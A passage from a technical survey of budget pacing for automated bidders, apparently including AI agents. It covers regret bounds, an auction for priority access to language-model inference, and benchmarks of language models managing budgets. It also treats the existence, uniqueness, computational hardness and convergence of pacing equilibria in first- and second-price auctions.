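where p̂(b) is again the estimated probability that b wins. Dividing by 1 + α doesn't change which bid is best, and gives p̂(b) × (v/(1 + α) − b). This is the problem of a first-price bidder who has no budget and values the item at v/(1 + α).

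So she still uses the multiplier first to scale down her value, then shades her bid as usual. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) cites an equilibrium for budgeted first-price auctions with the same two parts. But the right amount of shading depends on how rivals bid and is generally not a fixed percentage of value.

*No-Regret Algorithms in non-Truthful Auctions with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Aggarwal, Fikioris and Zhao, 2024) gives an example that, put in dollars, works as follows. A value maximiser has $50 to spend across 100 first-price auctions. Half the items are worth $1 to it and half are worth 50 cents, and the top rival bid is always 50 cents. If ties go to the value maximiser, it should bid 50 cents every time, which wins all 100 items, worth $75 in total. No single multiplier can do this. At 0.5, it wins only the $1 items, worth $50 in total. At 1,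 it pays full value for every item it wins, so its $50 buys only $50 of value.

To bid well, the bidder has to learn a curve from values to bids instead of one number, and how fast it can learn depends on what the auction reveals. Aggarwal, Fikioris and Zhao give an algorithm whose regret against the best reasonably smooth curve grows at about the square root of T, the number of auctions, if the top rival bid becomes public after each auction. If the bidder learns only whether it won, then in some markets every algorithm's regret grows at least as fast as T to the power of two-thirds. For 10,000 auctions, the square root is 100 and the two-thirds power is about 464. *No-regret Learning in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints* (2022) had already reached the square-root rate with rival bids revealed, but only for values unrelated to those bids.

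Many autobidders use a single multiplier in first-price auctions anyway. Gaitonde and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that outside software often has no access to the platform's estimate of how likely each viewer is to click. It can only submit one number, which the platform multiplies by that estimate. They prove that adaptive pacing then has regret of at most order T^(3/4) compared with the best fixed multiplier, which may be far from the best bidding strategy. An agent that estimates values itself has more freedom, so this defence applies less well to it.

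### An auction for faster answers

The inference auction by Harris and colleagues (September 2026) is one of the closest matches between this theory and AI systems. When a language model's servers are busy, providers usually let users pay for priority through two or three fixed-price tiers. In this auction, users bid instead. They bid what it would be worth to them to move a request from the back of the queue to the front, and moving it halfway counts for half as much.

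Serving requests strictly in order of their bids would be slow, because servers save work by processing prompts with the same opening text together and reusing the computation for the shared part. The auction therefore keeps these groups together and serves the group with the highest average bid first. Suppose two requests with bids of $6 and $2 share an opening, and an unrelated request has a bid of $5. The pair averages $4, so the $5 request is served before the $6 one.

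Each user pays for the harm her bids do to others, which generalises the second-price rule. Without the $5 bid, the pair would have gone first, for a total value of $6 + $1 = $7. With it, the $6 request is in the middle and the $2 request is last, for a total of only $3. The third user therefore pays the $4 difference for something worth $5 to her. Under this rule, honest bids are best in any single batch of requests.

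Users whose budget covers many batches need to pace their spending. Harris and colleagues give an autobidder for this that follows the four steps above, with batches in place of single auctions. Its square-root regret bound follows from the result of Lu and colleagues if users' values, the mix of prompts and rival bids all follow a stable pattern from batch to batch.

They tested the auction with a 32-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. Compared with an efficient schedule that ignored bids, the auction raised the total value to users by 12% to 18.6% when values were unrelated across requests, and by up to 100% when they were related. Response times barely changed. Ordering requests purely by bid would have created somewhat more value, but with average waits up to 12 times as long.

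In a simulation of 60 batches, pacing reduced total value by about 10% on average compared with honest bids in a single batch. When users have different multipliers, a less valuable request can outbid a more valuable one. For example, a user with a multiplier of 0.5 bids $5 for a request worth $10 and loses to a user who bids the full $6 that their request is worth. Harris and colleagues prove that the loss is limited by how much the multipliers of competing groups differ. If none is more than twice another, users get at least half of the achievable value.

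The pacing model suits this market because requests are numerous and cheap, the payment rule is truthful, and users keep what they don't spend. The main gap is that the experiments drew values at random, whereas a real user would have to say what a faster answer is worth for each request, or have software estimate it.

### Whether language models can pace unaided

An agent might not need a pacing algorithm if its language model could manage the budget itself, but the model would need some idea of how much it is going to spend. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tested this ability in GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The models worked on box-pushing puzzles, research questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse, where ordering stock over 24 weeks used up dollars, time and storage space. The budget in the first three settings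 was in tokens (the units of text a model generates) or turns.

The models first did each task without a budget. Lin and colleagues then replayed each run turn by turn, each time asking the same model either to give a range for how much more it would need or to declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the estimates were more often too low than too high. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success in over 70% of cases after using 60% of the budget. In the warehouse, the range contained the true figure only 17% to 50% of the time, depending on the model. Skill at a task was only weakly related to skill at predicting how much it would require.

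Stopping a run as soon as the model warned that it was impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failures, but it would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

These are forecasting errors. Adaptive pacing only compares the last payment with a target, so it needs no forecast. Even in the warehouse, projecting total cost from average spending so far was often about as accurate as the model's own estimate. But pacing can't determine whether the budget is enough to finish a project, which matters when the first purchase is useless without the next three.

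Models also overspend when they can see the prices. On the cheap-search questions from Wu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet went over budget 74% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99%. A simple scripted planner never went over budget on any kind of task, which suggests that ordinary code can keep spending within a budget. The planner had access to the correct answers, so its results don't show that it was better at research.

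In advertising, a prompted language model has the opposite problem. *LBM* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested small Qwen2.5 models as autobidders in a benchmark based on a real ad platform, with about five million impressions per campaign. The goal was to maximize conversions (such as sales) within a budget and a target cost per conversion. The table shows results on the main version of the benchmark. The Decision Transformer was trained on past bidding data and does not use a language model.

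| Bidder | Share of budget spent | Conversions |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, prompted only | 74% | 289 |
| Language model, trained by reinforcement learning to reason and bid in text | 86% | 327 |
| Decision Transformer | 88% | 364 |
| LBM | 94% | 382 |

LBM uses two language models. One with 3 billion parameters reads the campaign's history and writes advice, such as whether to raise or lower bids. A second, with 0.5 billion parameters, reads the advice and the raw numbers, then outputs the adjustment as a number rather than as text. Ordinary code places the individual bids. Platforms typically adjust bidding parameters only about every half-hour, which leaves time for the first model to reason.

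Most of the improvement over prompting seems to come from training on bidding data, since the Decision Transformer gets 26% more conversions than the prompted model, and LBM gets only 5% more than the Decision Transformer. Before the adviser was fine-tuned, using a larger model for it didn't help. Versions with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters got 376, 375 and 374 conversions. All of these models are much weaker than the best of late 2026, so a current model might do better from a prompt alone. *DARA* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also fine-tunes language models to allocate advertising budgets, partly to make them more precise with numbers.

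Training can teach a model to manage a budget without outside help. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (October 2026), Lamb, Golinski and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to complete tasks within a budget of tokens, tool calls or steps. The models saw their total and remaining budget at every turn, but before training they struggled to complete tasks within it. Rewarding them for finishing the task worked better when overspending was also penalised. With the penalty, they adapted their spending to the difficulty of the task and to the budget, even when they hadn't seen that budget in training. But each kind of budget needed its own trained version, and none of the budgets was in money.

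### Language models for values, code for bids

An alternative is to let the language model estimate what each item is worth to the user and have a pacing algorithm place the bids. The algorithm can enforce the budget exactly, and in a stable, truthful auction the square-root bound applies, with regret measured using the model's value estimates. The language model would also have to estimate the number of auctions. If it estimates 100 and only 50 take place, the target spend per auction is too low and about half the money may go unspent.

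Pacing automatically corrects some mistakes in the values. Suppose the model doubles every value in the first example, to $120, $90 and $100. The bidder would start to overspend, and α would rise until the multiplier fell from 0.7 to 0.35, which would return the bids to their original levels. This correction works only while the budget is tight. With money to spare, doubled values can lead a utility maximiser to pay more for things than they are worth.

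Uneven mistakes are more serious. If the model estimates the second item's value at $35 instead of $45, the bid at a multiplier of 0.7 is $24.50, and the user loses an item she should have won. Raising the multiplier doesn't help, because any multiplier high enough to win the second item now also wins the third, and the three together cost $90.

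## Equilibrium among budgeted bidders: when it exists, how many there are, and whether it can be computed

A bidder uses a pacing rule to respond to the prices she faces. In a market full of agents, those prices are mostly the bids of other agents that are also pacing. If one agent lowers its multiplier, a rival may win more items, run short of money and have to lower its own. Or the rival may pay less for items it was already winning, which lets it raise its multiplier. The third premise is that some set of multipliers exists at which this adjustment can stop. Such a set does exist in the standard models, but under second-price rules there may be several, and the same user can do well in one and badly in another.

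### Defining the equilibrium

Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues (2017), in *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets*, defined a pacing equilibrium for a group of second-price auctions in which every bidder has a budget and a single multiplier between 0 and 1. It consists of the multipliers and a division of the items that together meet four conditions:

1. Only the highest bidders for an item receive any of it.
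2. If anyone bids more than zero for an item, the bidders receive all of it between them.
3. No bidder spends more than her budget.
4. Any bidder with money left has a multiplier of 1.

The same conditions define an equilibrium for first-price auctions.

When bids tie, the equilibrium specifies what fraction of the item each tied bidder gets, and she pays that fraction of the price. Ties are common because a bidder often reaches her budget limit at the point where her bid equals a rival's. In advertising, an item can stand for thousands of similar impressions, so it can be divided. Conitzer and colleagues add that a bidder whose multiplier fluctuates slightly around the tie will win a share of the impressions anyway.

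Dividing an item into fractions makes less sense when the item is a lamp. Suppose two users want the same lamp, and each values it at $100 but has only $25 to spend. In the only pacing equilibrium, both multipliers are 1/2, the price is $50, and each user pays $25 for half the lamp. A coin toss for the whole lamp would keep each user's average spending at $25, but the winner would pay $50, twice her budget. If the lamp has to go to one person and budgets are strict, there is no pacing equilibrium. The loser spends nothing, so the fourth condition requires her to bid her full $100, and then the winner cannot afford the price. The third premise therefore depends on the second, which says that each purchase is small relative to the budget.

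### How it differs from a Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium in multipliers requires only that no bidder can do better by changing her own multiplier. A second-price pacing equilibrium comes close. A bidder with a multiplier below 1 has spent her whole budget, so if she raises her multiplier, she either wins nothing more or overspends. If she lowers it, she can only lose items that were worth more to her than they cost. A bidder with a multiplier of 1 is already bidding truthfully.

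A pacing equilibrium requires a bidder who wins nothing to bid her full values, while a Nash equilibrium would let her bid any amount too low to win. In a second-price auction, her losing bids can affect what other bidders pay. The definition of a pacing equilibrium also does not account for sabotage. By raising her multiplier, a bidder can raise the price of an item that a rival is winning and push the rival over budget. If the platform responds by removing the rival from some auctions, prices in those auctions fall, and the saboteur may end up better off.

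### One market, three equilibria

Suppose two users have $25 each. User 1 values item 1 at $100 and item 2 at $50, and user 2 values them the other way round. Under second-price rules, this market has three pacing equilibria.

| Multipliers (user 1, user 2) | Price of item 1 | Price of item 2 | User 1 receives | User 2 receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | $25 | $25 | Item 1, worth $100 | Item 2, worth $100 |
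| 2/3, 1/3 | $16.67 | $33.33 | Item 1 and a quarter of item 2, worth $112.50 | Three-quarters of item 2, worth $75 |
| 1/3, 2/3 | $33.33 | $16.67 | Three-quarters of item 1, worth $75 | Item 2 and a quarter of item 1, worth $112.50 |

With both multipliers at 1/2, each user bids $50 for her favourite and $25 for the other item, so each wins her favourite for $25.

At (2/3, 1/3), user 1 bids $66.67 for item 1 and $33.33 for item 2, while user 2 bids $16.67 and $33.33. User 1 wins item 1 for $16.67 and has $8.33 left. The two tie for item 2 at $33.33, so user 1 buys a quarter of it with the remaining $8.33 and user 2 buys the rest for $25. Both users spend their full budgets, and all four conditions hold.

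The lopsided equilibria exist because, in a second-price auction, one bidder's multiplier sets the other's costs. User 2's low bids make item 1 cheap for user 1, who then has money to bid up item 2. That makes item 2 expensive for user 2, which keeps her multiplier low. The same loop could equally favour user 2, and the users' values and budgets don't determine which of them it favours.

User 1's agent could therefore follow the pacing rule perfectly and deliver anything from $75 to $112.50 of value for the same $25. A user who judged agents by the value they delivered could think an agent was good when the market had just happened to reach an equilibrium that favored it.

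Under first-price rules, the only pacing equilibrium is (1/4, 1/4). Each user bids $25 for her favourite and $12.50 for the other item, wins her favourite and pays her whole budget. A utility maximiser would not want to stay there, because user 1 could cut her multiplier to just above 1/8, still beat user 2's bid of $12.50 for item 1 and keep almost half her money. A value maximiser with a single multiplier of at most 1 has no reason to change it, because raising it would take her over budget and lowering it could only lose her items. Whether agents would stay at a first-price pacing equilibrium therefore depends on whether they value unspent money.

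### Existence, and how much the choice of equilibrium matters

Conitzer and colleagues prove that every second-price market of this kind has at least one pacing equilibrium. The standard existence theorems require payoffs to change smoothly with bids, but in an auction one extra cent can win a whole item. The proof therefore starts with a smoothed version of the market, in which bidders close to the highest bid share the item and the penalty for overspending is steep but gradual. A standard theorem guarantees that this smoothed market has a Nash equilibrium. As the smoothing is reduced to zero, a sequence of these equilibria converges to a pacing equilibrium of the original market.

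The choice among equilibria can also affect bidders outside the main contest. In one of their examples, two bidders with $1 each compete for three items, and a third bidder with $100 wants only a fourth item, which she values at $100. Her only rival for it is one of the first two bidders, whose multiplier is either 1 or 0.01, depending on which of those two has the advantage in the contest for the other three items. She wins the fourth item in both of the equilibria they describe, but she pays $100 when her rival's multiplier is 1 and $1 when it is 0.01. The seller's total revenue is $102 in the first case and $3 in the second.

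Even a unique equilibrium can be sensitive to small budget changes under second-price rules. In another example, a bidder values each of two items at $100 and has a budget of $1.01. She wins the first for $1 and loses the second to a rich rival, who pays $100 because that is the first bidder's bid. If the first bidder's budget falls to 99 cents, she can no longer afford all of the first item, so her multiplier drops from 1 to 0.01. The rival then pays $1 for the second item, so a two-cent cut in one user's budget lowers another user's payment by $99.

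These cases were constructed, and Conitzer and colleagues very rarely found more than one equilibrium when they searched several families of random markets. *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets* (Afiouni and Kroer, 2026) shows that a market with a continuous flow of auctions has at most one equilibrium if each bidder's spending responds more to her own multiplier than to all her rivals' multipliers combined. The two-user example is far from meeting this condition, because around (1/2, 1/2) a small change in a user's own multiplier doesn't change what she pays. A large market meets it if every type of item attracts enough comparable bidders. Agents that buy common goods for thousands of similar users may satisfy this, but two collectors' agents that repeatedly bid against each other for the same rare records probably don't.

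### Why paying one's own bid makes the equilibrium unique

First-price markets always have a pacing equilibrium too, and Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Pacing Equilibrium in First-Price Auction Markets* that its multipliers are unique. A set of multipliers is affordable if it keeps every bidder within budget. If each bidder takes the higher of her multipliers from any two affordable sets, the resulting set is also affordable. Each bidder pays the same price per item as in the set her multiplier came from, and she wins no more than she did there because her rivals bid at least as much.

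It follows that one affordable set of multipliers is at least as high as every other for every bidder. This set is an equilibrium, and no lower set can be one. In a lower set, the bidders whose multipliers are below their highest affordable level together win no more items than they would at that level, and they pay less for each. At least one of them must then have money left while bidding below value, which breaks the fourth condition.

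Under second-price rules, the argument fails at its first step. In the two-user example, the multiplier pairs (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3) are both affordable. Taking the higher multiplier for each user gives (2/3, 2/3), and each would then owe $33.33 for her favourite item, which is more than her budget.

Ties can still allow more than one division of the items in a first-price market, but prices and each bidder's total surplus are the same in every equilibrium. The equilibrium is also less sensitive to budget changes, since an extra dollar in a bidder's budget never reduces the seller's revenue and raises it by at most a dollar. A larger budget can lower welfare, however, because a richer bidder can take items from a poorer one who values them more.

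The 2018 paper also shows that a shop with the right price tags would produce the same outcome. If each item in the example cost $25, each user would spend her budget on her favourite, and demand would exactly match supply.

### Computing the equilibrium

A first-price equilibrium is easy to compute. Conitzer and colleagues show that it solves a version of the Eisenberg–Gale program, a standard tool for finding prices in markets with budgets:

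maximise the sum over bidders of (B × log(u) − s)

Here B is a bidder's budget, s is the money she keeps, and u is the value of her items plus s. The other constraint is that bidders cannot receive more of an item than there is. The program is convex, so an algorithm can keep improving its answer without getting stuck at one that is only locally best. Once the program is solved, each bidder's multiplier is B/u. In the two-user example, each user gets her favourite item and keeps no money, so u is 100 and the multiplier is 25/100, or 1/4.

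In simulated markets with up to 8 bidders and 14 items, the program took less than 2 milliseconds. The researchers stopped at that size because their method for finding second-price equilibria did not scale to much larger markets.

*The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* (Chen, Kroer and Kumar, 2021) proves that finding a second-price pacing equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, so the only difficulty is finding it. Solving one is like following one-way corridors through a vast maze in which each room has at most one way in and one way out. Anyone who starts in a room with an exit but no entrance must eventually reach a dead end, but the walk may take longer than any computer could manage. PPAD-complete problems are at least as hard as every other problem in the class. They include finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, for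 which, after decades of work, nobody has found an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

The hardness comes from the same feature that creates the loop in the two-user example. Liu (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability of Pacing and Throttling Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions*, uses it to build logic circuits out of bidders. Suppose one bidder wins an item and another is the runner-up. If the runner-up's multiplier is high, the winner pays a lot, runs short of money and must lower her own multiplier. If the runner-up's multiplier is low, the winner has money left and must raise hers to 1. The pair works like a NOT gate, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and the two-user example resembles two of these gates connected in a ring. By connecting many such bidders, Liu creates markets whose equilibria encode the solutions to other hard problems.

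Approximate equilibria are also hard to find. In a γ-approximate equilibrium, a bidder may have a multiplier below 1 as long as she has spent at least a fraction 1 − γ of her budget. Chen and Li (2025), in *Constant Inapproximability of Pacing Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions*, proved that finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard for any constant γ below 1/3. Liu extends this to every constant γ below 1, so the problem remains hard even if bidders need to spend only 1% of their budgets before they may have multipliers below 1. At γ = 1 the problem is trivial, because everyone can bid zero.

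All of this concerns the worst case. *Pacing Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions with Few Goods* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds an exact equilibrium in polynomial time when the number of goods is fixed, and a similar result covers a fixed number of bidders. Since one good can stand for many identical units, it might be feasible to compute an equilibrium for a market in three grades of computing time, however many agents took part. But in a market with many agents and many different goods, a regulator who knew every user's values and budget might still be unable to compute one. Pacing agents could not be sure of reaching an equilibrium quickly either, because if they always did, simulating them would be a fast way to compute it.

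### Several slots in one auction

Shopping sites usually sell several sponsored positions at once, and one seller may promote several products in the same search. In *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping*, Hansen, Li and Nie (2026) study auctions in which each seller sets its bids by scaling the values of all its products by one multiplier. The site ranks the products by bid, and for each product the seller pays the next-highest bid from a different seller. Dütting and colleagues had already proved that an equilibrium always exists when sellers have return-on-spend constraints.

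Hansen and colleagues prove that the problem is hard even with only one auction, unlike in a second-price market with few goods. Finding even a γ-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every fixed γ below 1, with either budgets or return-on-spend constraints. This remains true if the site displays every product and all positions attract equally many clicks, so that the ranking affects only the payments. In some of these auctions, every exact equilibrium involves irrational numbers, so it can't be written out exactly as fractions. The sponsored results that a shopping agent reads may therefore have been impossible to predict.

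A pacing equilibrium can still exist and be computed when a platform sells several things at once. *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* (Afiouni and Kroer, 2026) studies platforms that choose the feasible outcome with the highest total of scaled bids and charge each buyer her own bid, for example to sell ranked advertising positions or divide up limited computing capacity. Under mild conditions on the feasible outcomes and the buyers' values, a pacing equilibrium exists, and its multipliers are unique and can be computed with a convex program. However, the comparison with price tags does not always hold, and it fails even for ranked positions sold at first-price rules.

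### When agents choose their multipliers strategically

These first-price results assume that a bidder's multiplier is as high as her budget allows. A utility maximiser might choose a lower one to save money. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian, 2026) studies first-price auctions without budgets in which every bidder does this. It looks for pure Nash equilibria, in which each bidder chooses a single multiplier instead of randomising.

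There may not be one. Their example, scaled up to dollars, has two bidders and two items. Bidder 1 values item 1 at $5 and item 2 at $10, and bidder 2 values them at $5 and $3. Every possible outcome gives someone a reason to change:

- If bidder 2 wins both items, bidder 1 can take item 2 for about $3 or less and gain around $7.
- If bidder 1 wins both, bidder 2 can outbid her for item 1 unless bidder 1 is bidding her full values. In that case bidder 1 makes no profit and would rather bid less and win only item 2.
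- If bidder 2 wins item 1 and bidder 1 wins item 2, each can save money by lowering her multiplier until she only just keeps her item. Each cut makes room for another. Once both multipliers are near zero, bidder 1 can take both items for almost nothing.

Bidder 1 cannot win only item 1, because any multiplier that wins it also wins item 2. Whatever multipliers the two bidders choose, at least one of them could gain more than 80 cents by changing its multiplier.

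Deciding whether a market has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed equilibrium quickly, but deciding whether one exists is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. As with second-price pacing, the problem becomes tractable if the number of bidders or items is fixed.

Even when an equilibrium exists, it may waste value. Suppose a bidder values two items at $10 each. Nobody else wants the first, and two rivals each value the second at $5.10. With a multiplier of zero, she gets the first item free and gains $10. To win the second, she needs a multiplier of at least 0.51, but the multiplier applies to both items, so she would pay $5.10 for each and gain only $9.80. She therefore lets a rival win the second item, and the total value is $15.10 instead of $20. An agent that could set each bid separately would bid almost nothing for the first item and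 win the second for about $5.10.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that every equilibrium achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best achievable welfare. In some markets even the best equilibrium comes arbitrarily close to that limit, so helping bidders coordinate on a better one would not remove the worst-case loss. The hardness result also applies to markets with budgets, because a budget may be too large to matter. How much welfare budgeted bidders can lose in this game is still unknown.

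### Predicting what agents will pay

Predicting a single outcome for an agent market therefore requires a pricing rule that makes the equilibrium unique and agents that are willing to stay there. First-price rules do better at making the equilibrium unique, but agents are more willing to stay at an equilibrium under second-price rules. The inference auction by Harris and colleagues, for example, has a truthful payment rule, but the uniqueness proof for first-price pacing does not cover users who pace a budget across many batches.

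In a 2018 paper, Conitzer and colleagues simulated first-price auctions with random values and measured how much surplus a bidder could gain by deviating while everyone else's multiplier stayed at its equilibrium level. If she could change only her multiplier, the gain was usually close to zero once there were six bidders. If she could set a separate bid in every auction, the gain was sometimes large, although it shrank as the market grew. An agent that reasons about each purchase can set separate bids, so it may have a reason to deviate.

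Almost all the simulated bidders had tight budgets. When the researchers doubled the budgets, the bidders with the most budget left over tended to have the most to gain from deviating from the equilibrium. A user who sets a generous limit as a precaution and would like most of it back is in the same position as those bidders. Her agent has good reason to bid less than its pacing multiplier implies, so the first-price equilibrium is a poor predictor of what the agent will pay.

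## Whether bidders that adapt to one another settle down

Every standard second-price market has a pacing equilibrium, but bidders who keep adjusting their multipliers won't necessarily reach one. Even if they don't, each might still have low regret, though that isn't guaranteed either. A bidder has low regret if she gets nearly as much as she could have with hindsight, given what her rivals bid.

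Low regret also doesn't guarantee that a user gets as much value as a rival with the same budget. In the lopsided equilibrium of the earlier example, where two users have $25 each, user 2 gets $75 of value and her rival gets $112.50. User 2 still has no regret, because no other bids would have gotten her more value at the prices her rival's bids set.

The square-root bound on the regret of adaptive pacing assumes a stable market, so it also leaves open whether bidders that adapt to one another settle down. If a bidder's rivals are pacing too, their bids depend on what she did earlier, and the market may never become stable.

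### Markets that settle

*Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets*, which introduced adaptive pacing, also proves that bidders who all use it converge under certain conditions. One condition is that bidders' values are independent of one another. Another is strong monotonicity, which requires that when several multipliers change at once, the bidders' spending moves, on balance, in the same direction. Chen and colleagues consider both conditions unlikely to hold in practice.

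Afiouni and Kroer proved in November 2026 that their condition for a unique equilibrium also makes bidders converge, and it is easier to interpret. The condition is that each bidder's spending responds more to her own multiplier than to all her rivals' multipliers combined. When a rival's multiplier rises in a second-price market, a bidder pays more for any items she keeps whose price that rival sets (the price effect) and loses some items she had only narrowly won (the displacement effect). The condition holds if displacement cancels more than half of the total price effect.

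When the condition holds, bidders' adjustments shrink toward zero. Suppose it holds by a wide enough margin that when rivals' multipliers are 10% away from equilibrium, a bidder's best reply is at most 8% away. Her rivals' best replies are then at most 6.4% away, and after ten rounds everyone is within about 1% of the equilibrium. Afiouni and Kroer prove that this happens even if bidders update at different times. Bidders who react only to their own payments also converge if the condition holds at all the relevant multipliers and they gradually reduce their step sizes.

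The condition fails for a bidder who wins everything by a wide margin, because a slightly higher rival bid raises her costs without taking anything from her, and a small change in her own multiplier doesn't change what she spends. Afiouni and Kroer calculate how dominant a bidder can be when each bidder's value for an impression varies randomly. With a moderate amount of variation, the market converges if no bidder could win more than about 86% of any type of item, whatever the multipliers. Many weak rivals can be enough. With the same variation, if each rival's average bid at the rival's lowest relevant multiplier is a tenth of the bidder's average value, their formula requires 16 rivals for each type of item.

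Under first-price rules, when a rival bids more, a bidder may lose items but never pays more for the items it keeps. The condition therefore always holds in a first-price market with a continuous flow of auctions, and bidders who keep choosing the highest multiplier they can afford converge to the unique equilibrium.

Some evidence suggests that second-price markets settle too. When Conitzer and colleagues ran adaptive pacing in simulated markets, the division of items was close to the equilibrium they had computed separately. But Gaitonde and colleagues warn against assuming convergence, and prove a guarantee about total welfare that doesn't depend on it.

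### Two stable outcomes with two bidders

*Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) studies value maximisers that have no budgets but must get at least a dollar of value per dollar spent. Each bidder raises its multiplier while its value exceeds its payments, and lowers it while they exceed its value. Unlike the multipliers in a pacing equilibrium, these can rise above 1.

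The paper's first example, stated in dollars, has the same values as the earlier one. Each user's favourite is worth $100 to her, and the other item is worth $50. If both multipliers are 2, each user wins her favourite for $100, exactly what it is worth to her, so neither multiplier changes.

A small difference between the multipliers can upset this balance. Suppose user 1's multiplier is slightly above 2 and user 2's is slightly below. User 2 pays a little more than $100 for her favourite, so her agent lowers its multiplier. That makes item 1 cheaper for user 1, whose agent raises its multiplier. The gap widens until user 1's multiplier is about 2 and user 2's is 1. User 1 then wins both items, paying $150 for goods worth $150 to her, and user 2 gets nothing. If user 2 had started with the slightly higher multiplier, she would have won both.

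Paes Leme and colleagues prove that two bidders always converge if their values are spread smoothly and their multipliers don't grow without limit. But if a market has two stable outcomes, predicting which user would get the goods requires knowing where the multipliers started.

### Cycles with three bidders and chaos

With a third bidder, the multipliers may never stop moving. The example resembles rock-paper-scissors:

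| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1's value | $100 | $50 | $0 |
| User 2's value | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| User 3's value | $50 | $0 | $100 |

As long as the multipliers are fairly close together, each user wins her favourite item at a price set by the user who values it at $50. If user 1's multiplier rises, user 2 pays more and has to lower her own multiplier. User 3 then pays less and raises hers. This makes user 1 pay more, so she has to lower her multiplier, which starts the same sequence in reverse.

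There is an equilibrium here with all three multipliers at 2, but any imbalance between them grows. When Paes Leme and colleagues simulated a version with smoothly spread values, the multipliers cycled indefinitely, and three random starting points all led to the same cycle.

They also simulated longer rings, in which each bidder sets the price for the next. A ring of four settled with alternating high and low multipliers, while a ring of five cycled. Bidders in a ring act like the NOT gates from the previous section. Four gates in a ring can alternate between 1 and 0, but in a ring of three or five, two neighbours would have to be equal, which a NOT gate doesn't allow. Nine bidders, arranged in three linked rings of three, produced a pattern that never exactly repeated.

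As long as the multipliers stay within a fixed range, each bidder's average shortfall against its return target over a period of length T shrinks in proportion to 1/T. An advertiser could therefore see in a monthly report that the target had been met and not notice that the bids had swung up and down all month. Someone who bought only once would get a good or bad price depending on when in the cycle they bought.

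Changing the pricing rule can stop the cycles. In one simulated market, Paes Leme and colleagues charged the winner a weighted average of the winning bid and the second-highest bid. The multipliers converged when the second-highest bid's weight was below about 85%. They also prove that every market of this kind converges to multipliers of 1 under pure first-price rules, although scaling all values by one number may not be the best way to bid under those rules.

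Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, show that the multipliers can move chaotically, meaning that a tiny difference in their starting values grows exponentially until the paths are unrelated. They design a market whose multipliers approximate, as closely as desired, the voltages and current in Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit known for its chaotic behaviour. This elaborate design needs minimum prices chosen to reproduce the circuit's response, and extra bidders whose multipliers fall when another bidder's multiplier rises.

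Chaos can also appear with only two bidders and two items if the bidders adjust in steps that are too large, so that they repeatedly overshoot and overcorrect. Smaller steps may prevent this kind of chaos, but they don't prevent the kind in the imitation of Chua's circuit, where the multipliers adjust continuously. In a chaotic market, nobody could forecast individual bids far ahead, even with a perfect model of every agent, because a rounding error in the starting values would eventually make the forecast wrong. Long-run averages may still be predictable.

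### What fluctuating bids cost

Yang, Kumar and Kroer (October 2026) show in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* that pacing bidders cannot, in general, all have low regret without converging. By contrast, players of ordinary repeated games, which have no budgets, can all have low regret even when computing a Nash equilibrium is hard.

Their first result concerns a single bidder. Recall that a utility maximiser's multiplier is 1/(1 + α), where α is the price she puts on her budget. Under a condition on how her spending responds to α, Yang and colleagues prove that

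regret ≥ (κ/2) × sum over auctions of (α − average α)² + α\* × unspent budget − v̄

Here α\* is the best fixed α in hindsight, v̄ is an upper limit on the value of any item, and κ (kappa) measures how strongly her spending responds to a change in α. If α is 0.5 in half the auctions and 1.5 in the other half, its average is 1 and each squared difference from that average is 0.25. A bidder who stays within her budget then loses at least κ/8 per auction on average, apart from a one-time term of v̄, however long the bidding lasts.

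She loses money because she applies different standards at different times. When α is 0.5, she buys anything that offers more than $1.50 of value per dollar, but when α is 1.5 she requires more than $2.50. She may therefore buy something that offers $1.60 per dollar in one auction and turn down $2.40 per dollar in another. Moving a dollar from the first purchase to the second would have gained her 80 cents of value.

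Yang and colleagues suggest that platforms could monitor how much multipliers fluctuate as a simple sign of high regret. A user's agent could do the same with its own multiplier. But regret is calculated as if the rivals' bids would have stayed the same. If the agent had bid more steadily, its rivals would have bid differently, and the user might have gained less than the calculated regret.

The second result concerns all the bidders together. Yang and colleagues prove that unless efficient randomised algorithms can solve PPAD-hard problems, no efficient procedure can guarantee every bidder low regret while keeping everyone within her constraints. The proof works by turning such a procedure into a way to compute an equilibrium:

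1. Take a market whose pacing equilibrium is hard to compute, and mix in a few auctions with smoothly spread values, so that κ is above zero for every bidder.
2. Suppose the procedure gives every bidder low regret and almost no overspending. By the first result, no α can fluctuate much, and no bidder who is holding back her bids can have much money left.
3. Nearly constant multipliers that nearly exhaust the budgets are close to a pacing equilibrium, which can be read off from the history of the auctions.
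4. The procedure has therefore found an approximate equilibrium quickly, although that problem is PPAD-hard.

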